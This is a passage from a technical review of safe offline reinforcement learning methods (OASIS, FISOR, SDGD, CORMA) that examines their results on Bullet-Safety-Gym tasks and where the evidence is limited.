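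This framework covers synthetic data because a set of generated transitions implies a model of what follows each action. The difficulty is that δ is the largest error over all states and actions, including those never recorded. δ is also too strict a measure for a machine with predictable physics. If a prediction is a millimetre off, it puts the ball in a different state from the real one, so the two distributions don't overlap and δ is 1. The safe horizon then falls to 1 + ε, which is too short to be a useful guarantee. Kim and Sreenath's bound avoids this problem by measuring how far off the prediction is, but it is weak at boundary lines. PROCO's first theorem holds only if the prediction is exactly correct.

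A small δ would still not be enough by itself, because all these bounds concern a policy's exact value in the model, while offline algorithms use a critic's estimates of it. Edge-of-reach states can ruin those estimates even with perfect dynamics, when δ is 0 and the safe horizon is infinite.

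## Results when demonstrations are unsafe, timid or few

The theorems are too weak to show whether OASIS works, so the evidence for it has to come from experiments. In 2024, Yao and colleagues tested it on six Bullet-Safety-Gym tasks, in which a ball, a car and a drone each performed Run and Circle. They prepared full, tempting and conservative datasets, and hybrid datasets with few trajectories of medium reward and medium cost. The main results are for tempting data.

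### Six tasks with tempting data

The comparison has eight baselines. Four of them are plain imitation, BCQ-Lag, the Constrained Decision Transformer (CDT) and FISOR. The other four are:

- CPQ, the method of Xu, Zhan and Zhu, which treats actions unlike the recorded ones as unsafe;
- COptiDICE, which estimates how to reweight the recorded states and actions to match the best safe policy;
- BEAR-Lag, which resembles BCQ-Lag but has a different rule for staying near the data;
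- CVAE-BCQL, which is BCQ-Lag trained on data from a conditional variational autoencoder instead of a diffusion model.

The table gives normalised reward, then normalised cost, with κ = 20. Each number is the mean of three training runs, and bold type marks a mean cost within the limit.

| Method | Ball-Run | Car-Run | Drone-Run | Ball-Circle | Car-Circle | Drone-Circle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
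| Imitation | 0.55 / 2.04 | 0.94 / 1.50 | 0.62 / 3.48 | 0.73 / 2.53 | 0.59 / 3.39 | 0.82 / 3.29 |
| CPQ | 0.25 / 1.34 | 0.63 / 1.43 | 0.13 / 2.29 | **0.39 / 0.73** | **0.64 / 0.12** | 0.01 / 3.16 |
| COptiDICE | 0.63 / 3.13 | **0.90 / 0.28** | 0.71 / 3.87 | 0.73 / 2.83 | 0.52 / 3.56 | **0.35 / 0.12** |
| BEAR-Lag | 0.65 / 4.38 | 0.55 / 8.44 | 0.10 / 3.72 | 0.89 / 2.84 | 0.80 / 2.89 | 0.89 / 4.03 |
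| BCQ-Lag | 0.51 / 1.96 | 0.96 / 2.31 | 0.76 / 5.19 | 0.76 / 2.62 | 0.79 / 3.25 | 0.88 / 3.90 |
| CDT | 0.35 / 1.56 | **0.96 / 0.67** | 0.84 / 7.56 | 0.73 / 1.36 | 0.71 / 2.39 | 0.17 / 1.08 |
| FISOR | **0.17 / 0.04** | **0.85 / 0.15** | 0.44 / 2.52 | **0.28 / 0.00** | **0.24 / 0.15** | **0.49 / 0.02** |
| CVAE-BCQL | 0.25 / 1.40 | **0.88 / 0.00** | 0.21 / 2.80 | 0.49 / 1.39 | 0.60 / 1.77 | 0.01 / 3.31 |
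| OASIS | **0.28 / 0.79** | **0.85 / 0.02** | **0.13 / 0.79** | **0.70 / 0.45** | **0.76 / 0.89** | **0.60 / 0.25** |

OASIS was the only method to stay within the limit on all six tasks, and it earned the most reward of the safe methods on five. Its advantage was largest on Ball-Circle, where it earned a reward of 0.70, compared with 0.39 for the best safe baseline.

The exception was Car-Run, where four baselines were also safe and matched or beat OASIS's reward of 0.85, with CDT reaching 0.96. Tempting data evidently caused little difficulty on this task.

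On Drone-Run, OASIS was the only safe method, but it earned a reward of just 0.13. In later tests by Chen and colleagues, CDT trained on the benchmark's full Drone-Run recordings earned 0.58 at a cost of about 3 per episode. The two reward scales differ slightly, but a safe drone can evidently make much more progress than it did with OASIS.

### Safe on average, unsafe in some runs

On Car-Circle, OASIS's normalised cost over three runs had a mean of 0.89 and a standard deviation of 0.59. The highest of any three numbers is at least 0.58 standard deviations above their mean, so at least one of the three policies must have had a cost of about 1.23 or more. That is about 25 steps out of bounds, against a limit of 20.

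The mean cost on Drone-Run was 0.79 ± 0.54, and the same calculation shows that at least one policy had a cost of 1.10 or more. On Ball-Run (0.79 ± 0.37), the worst policy was at or above the limit. An engineer who trained a single policy on one of these tasks could easily have ended up with an unsafe one. Only Car-Run, Ball-Circle and Drone-Circle leave a comfortable margin below the limit.

### How much the generator contributed

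BCQ-Lag is the most informative baseline because OASIS uses the same learning algorithm and changes only the data. Training on the generated data lowered BCQ-Lag's average cost over the six tasks from 3.21 to 0.53 and its average reward from 0.78 to 0.55.

However, the autoencoder's data also lowered BCQ-Lag's cost on every task, to an average of 1.78, even though that data hardly changed with the requested cost and reward. So about half of the reduction may not depend on steering. The autoencoder's data cut the average reward to 0.41 as well, so it may have produced less capable policies. OASIS reduced cost further while keeping more of the reward, which is hard to explain without steering.

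None of the eight baselines imitates only the safe trajectories. In Gong and colleagues' tests, this simple method had an average cost of 0.82 on Bullet-Safety-Gym. It could have been a strong baseline here, since tempting data still contains a few safe trajectories. The generator was also trained on those few, so the experiment doesn't show that OASIS can generate safe behaviour from data that contains none.

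### Timid and mixed recordings

Yao and colleagues report the results for the other datasets only in plots. These cover Ball-Circle and Car-Circle, and the cost limit varies by dataset. According to the paper, most baselines still failed to learn a safe policy, and OASIS again earned the most reward of the safe methods.

When the data is conservative, it is hard to earn more reward than the recorded driving did. The generator has to produce faster driving than most of its training data contains, and the cost model has to assess that driving after training on few violations. Success on two simple robots is encouraging but doesn't show how well the method would work on one that is harder to control. PROCO provides better evidence for recordings with no violations at all. Its simulated violations made most policies safe but greatly reduced their reward.

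### Little synthetic data is not little real data

Yao and colleagues also varied the amount of training data on Ball-Circle. BCQ-Lag learned a good policy from a generated dataset less than 2% the size of the original. The baselines did much worse when trained on small samples of the original recordings.

The paper calls this high data efficiency, but the generator had learned from the whole original dataset, while the baselines were trained on only a small sample of it. The test therefore shows that a few well-chosen transitions are enough to train a policy once a good generator exists. It doesn't cover the case where an engineer has only a few recordings, in which the diffusion model, the inverse dynamics model and the cost model would all have less to learn from.

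A fair test of how methods cope with few demonstrations would train the generator and the baselines on the same few episodes. SynthER's small-data experiments come closer to this because its generator learned from the reduced dataset. However, that dataset still included transitions from nearly every situation, and the experiments measured only reward.

The result is still useful for checking synthetic data. If one generated transition for every fifty recorded ones is enough, an engineer has time to replay every generated transition in a slow simulator, or to have people inspect a large share of them.

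### How much the cost varied

The only setting that Yao and colleagues varied in the generator was the number of denoising steps. The table gives reward, then cost.

| Denoising steps | Ball-Circle | Ball-Run |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.71 / 0.72 | 0.29 / 0.16 |
| 20 | 0.70 / 0.45 | 0.28 / 0.79 |
| 40 | 0.71 / 0.99 | 0.29 / 0.00 |

They conclude that performance doesn't change much, which is true of the reward. The cost varied more, from 0.45 to 0.99 on Ball-Circle and from 0.00 to 0.79 on Ball-Run. Every average cost is within the limit, but at 40 steps on Ball-Circle it was 0.99 ± 0.13, so at least one run must have exceeded the limit.

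The main experiments use 20 steps, which gave the lowest cost on one task and the highest on the other. This looks more like chance than an effect of the number of steps. But on Ball-Circle, the gap between 20 and 40 steps is about four times the spread among the runs at either setting. If chance caused the gap, it must have affected all three runs together, as would happen if they shared one generator. The reported spread would then understate how much the cost could change with a newly trained generator.

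On Ball-Run, the reward was the same whether the cost was 0.00 or 0.79. The policies in the main table therefore incurred most of the cost they were allowed without earning any more reward.

### FISOR: weighting the recorded actions

FISOR, published in 2024, also uses a diffusion model, but to choose actions rather than to make data. The model learns to remove noise from recorded actions, given the state, and each example has a weight:

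loss = w(s, a) · ‖ε − ε̂‖²

The weight depends on FISOR's feasibility critic. In a feasible state, an action gets zero weight if the critic predicts that it makes a violation unavoidable. Otherwise, its weight increases with its expected reward. In an infeasible state, reward doesn't affect the weight, and actions that reduce the coming violation get the most weight. Zheng and colleagues proved that training with this loss produces the desired policy without a separate classifier to guide the sampling.

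Suppose a ball is approaching the boundary line and can still stop in time. In nine of the ten recordings from this situation, it accelerates until it can no longer stop in time, and in the other it brakes. FISOR gives the nine zero weight, so the policy learns to brake even though braking was rare. If no recording showed braking, every example would have zero weight and the policy would have nothing to copy in that state. FISOR can learn from tempting data without generating new data, but like other kinds of reweighting, it is limited by what the data covers.

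When it runs, the policy samples 16 actions and takes the one the critic rates safest. Zheng and colleagues tested the method on 26 tasks, with cost limits of 10 in Safety-Gymnasium and 5 in the other simulators, and it met the limit on every task with the same settings. The method aims for zero violations but doesn't fully achieve this, since its average cost in Safety-Gymnasium was 3.5 per episode.

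Each part of the method matters. On six Safety-Gymnasium tasks, the average normalised cost was

- 0.53 with the full method;
- 2.27 with a single bell curve in place of the diffusion model;
- 4.09 with no training on what to do in infeasible states.

The last figure shows the value of recovery examples. Replacing the feasibility critic with an ordinary cost critic cut the average reward in Bullet-Safety-Gym from 0.39 to about −0.03, because the cost critic marked far too many states as dangerous.

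Two later methods develop similar ideas. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Diffusion Policies* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) also trains a diffusion policy, but penalises it when its predicted cost exceeds the limit. It uses the higher of two cost critics' estimates to counteract the tendency to choose actions whose cost a critic underestimates. The policy was safe on all 12 tasks tested, and its normalised cost never exceeded 0.45. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (November 2026) achieved higher rewards than FISOR on two tasks in which a car must reach goals (0.61 compared with 0.49, and 0.21 compared with 0.06). Both this method and FISOR were safe on average on these tasks, although the new method's cost on the harder one was 0.65 ± 1.10.

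### Safe Decoupled Guidance Diffusion: planning within a limit

Safe Decoupled Guidance Diffusion (SDGD), published in May 2026, is the planner by Chen and colleagues that replans after every few steps. The trajectories it aims for have the distribution

p(τ) ∝ p_β(τ) · [1 if C(τ) ≤ ℓ, otherwise 0] · exp(λR(τ))

where p_β is the distribution of the recordings, ℓ is the cost limit for the stretch and λ sets the preference for reward. Classifier-free guidance handles the limit, and the gradient of a learned reward predictor handles the last factor.

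In many recordings, high reward and high cost go together, so following the reward gradient can push a plan over the limit. SDGD therefore changes the labels from which the reward predictor learns. If a recorded stretch incurs any cost in its first f steps, the program subtracts a penalty from its reward. The penalty is large enough to rank every such stretch below every stretch with a clean start. For a 32-step stretch with rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, it has to exceed

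(1 − 0.99³²) / (1 − 0.99) ≈ 27.5

Cost later in the stretch brings no penalty, because the planner will have replanned by then. This reasoning fails in infeasible states. If a car will hit a wall in eight steps whatever it does, its next four steps still incur no cost, so with f = 4 the reward predictor predicts no penalty. The cost limit on the whole stretch has to catch such cases. Chen and colleagues found that without the relabelling, strong reward guidance led the planner to exceed the limit, and that a larger f made the planner more cautious.

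With a cost limit of 10, SDGD was safe on 36 of the benchmark's 38 tasks, compared with 27 for FISOR and 16 for CDT. According to the SDGD paper, it also earned the most reward of the safe methods on 21 tasks. Its average reward was slightly lower than FISOR's (0.33 against 0.35), so its advantage was in safety.

The planner makes only 2.1 decisions per second on a workstation graphics card, so a car travelling at 10 metres per second would cover almost 5 metres between decisions. OASIS does all its denoising before training the policy, which then needs only BCQ-Lag's small networks to act.

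### The same six tasks side by side

No published test compares OASIS, FISOR and SDGD under the same conditions, but their results cover the same six Bullet-Safety-Gym tasks. The table gives normalised reward, then *total* cost per episode so that the limits are comparable. The tempting-data results come from Yao and colleagues, with a cost limit of 20, and the full-data results come from Chen and colleagues, with a cost limit of 10. The reward scales differ slightly.

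| Task | OASIS, tempting data | FISOR, tempting data | FISOR, full data | SDGD, full data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball-Run | 0.28 / 16 | 0.17 / 1 | 0.18 / 1 | 0.26 / 1 |
| Car-Run | 0.85 / 0 | 0.85 / 3 | 0.76 / 0 | 0.97 / 0 |
| Drone-Run | 0.13 / 16 | 0.44 / 50 | 0.17 / 0 | 0.35 / 6 |
| Ball-Circle | 0.70 / 9 | 0.28 / 0 | 0.29 / 0 | 0.49 / 8 |
| Car-Circle | 0.76 / 18 | 0.24 / 3 | 0.39 / 0 | 0.40 / 9 |
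| Drone-Circle | 0.60 / 5 | 0.49 / 0 | 0.49 / 1 | −0.09 / 46 |

FISOR's rewards on both ball tasks were just as low with full data as with tempting data. Yao and colleagues attribute its low rewards on tempting data to a shortage of good trajectories, but a better explanation for these tasks is that FISOR aims for zero cost and doesn't use the allowance of 20. Tempting data made FISOR's results seriously worse only on Drone-Run, where the cost rose from 0 to 50. An engineer who wants as few violations as possible might therefore do better with FISOR than with synthetic data on many tempting datasets.

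OASIS has a clearer advantage when some safety cost is acceptable. On Ball-Circle, it earned a reward of 0.70, while SDGD earned 0.49 at about the same cost, even though OASIS learned from worse data. On the Run tasks, however, SDGD earned about as much reward as OASIS or more, at an equal or lower cost.

A full set of ordinary recordings can also make synthetic data unnecessary. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, CCAC, an actor-critic method that takes the cost limit as an input, scored 0.73 on Ball-Circle and 0.72 on Car-Circle, with a cost of about 2 per episode on both. However, CCAC isn't a dependable alternative, because it was unsafe on 18 of the 38 tasks.

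### What reruns show

Methods often do better in their own papers than in later tests by other groups. Zheng and colleagues found FISOR safe on all 26 of their tasks. When Chen and colleagues reran it, it was safe on 24 of those 26 tasks but on only three of the benchmark's other 12. On one task where a car pushes a box, the normalised cost rose from 0.28 to 1.75 under the same limit of 10. OASIS's main results cover just six tasks, so a similar drop on other tasks would not be surprising.

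One later paper, *CORMA* (Ni, You and colleagues, October 2026), reruns OASIS as a baseline on tasks with several cost limits at once. Two tasks limit boundary violations and high speed, and eight also penalise low speed, so that a robot can't stay safe by crawling. The paper's own method, also called CORMA, uses a separate network for each constraint to predict how much reward is achievable within that limit. It combines the predictions into one reward target, and a sequence model chooses actions to match.

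OASIS was designed for a single cost, so Ni and colleagues adapted it by counting a trajectory as acceptable only if it met every cost limit. The table gives averages over the ten tasks. The cost shown is a policy's highest normalised cost, so a policy is safe only if it meets all its limits. CAPS, another baseline, switches among several trained policies according to the limit.

| Method | Average reward | Average highest cost | Safe tasks |
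|---|---|---|---|
| BCQ-Lag | 0.81 | 1.46 | 1 of 10 |
| OASIS | 0.80 | 1.11 | 5 of 10 |
| CAPS | 0.79 | 1.02 | 7 of 10 |
| CCAC | 0.83 | 1.04 | 7 of 10 |
| CORMA | 0.85 | 0.94 | 10 of 10 |

OASIS again made BCQ-Lag safer, this time with almost no loss of reward, but the improvement was much smaller than in the original paper. Its worst results were on the three Circle tasks with three limits, where its highest cost per task ranged from 1.18 for the ball to 1.78 for the drone. On the five Safety-Gymnasium tasks, all its cost scores were between 0.97 and 1.01, too close to the limit for the number of safe tasks to mean much.

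The rerun doesn't refute the original results, because it used the benchmark's own recordings instead of tempting ones, and BCQ-Lag had less room to improve. The adaptation may also have handicapped OASIS by reducing several costs to a single yes-or-no judgement. All the methods scored at least 0.65 on the button-pressing task, where safe policies usually earn almost nothing, so the limits were probably looser than in other studies. The evidence that OASIS succeeds on tempting data therefore still comes from one group's experiments.

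### Real robots, few recordings and wrong labels

Yao and colleagues tested OASIS only in simulation, and so did Ni and colleagues when they reran it. Chen and colleagues leave real-world validation of SDGD to future work. WorldSample used synthetic data to improve learning on a real robot arm, but the robot kept practising and had no cost limit.

Neither OASIS paper tests a generator trained on fewer recordings. FISOR doesn't use a generator, but Zheng and colleagues warn that a small dataset could still hurt its performance.

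OASIS has also not been tested with corrupted cost labels, although tempting data could make it especially sensitive to them. Suppose 95% of the recorded stretches contain a violation, and a faulty sensor records no cost for a tenth of those. About two thirds of the stretches labelled zero-cost (9.5 in every 14.5) would then be unsafe, and a generator conditioned on zero cost would learn mostly from violations. If the data had equal numbers of safe and unsafe stretches, the same fault would affect only one in eleven of the zero-cost examples.

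The cost model would learn from the same faulty labels, so its predictions might not reveal the problem. A researcher could measure the effect by setting a known share of the cost labels to zero, training the generator and policy as usual, and running the policy in the simulator with the correct cost rule.
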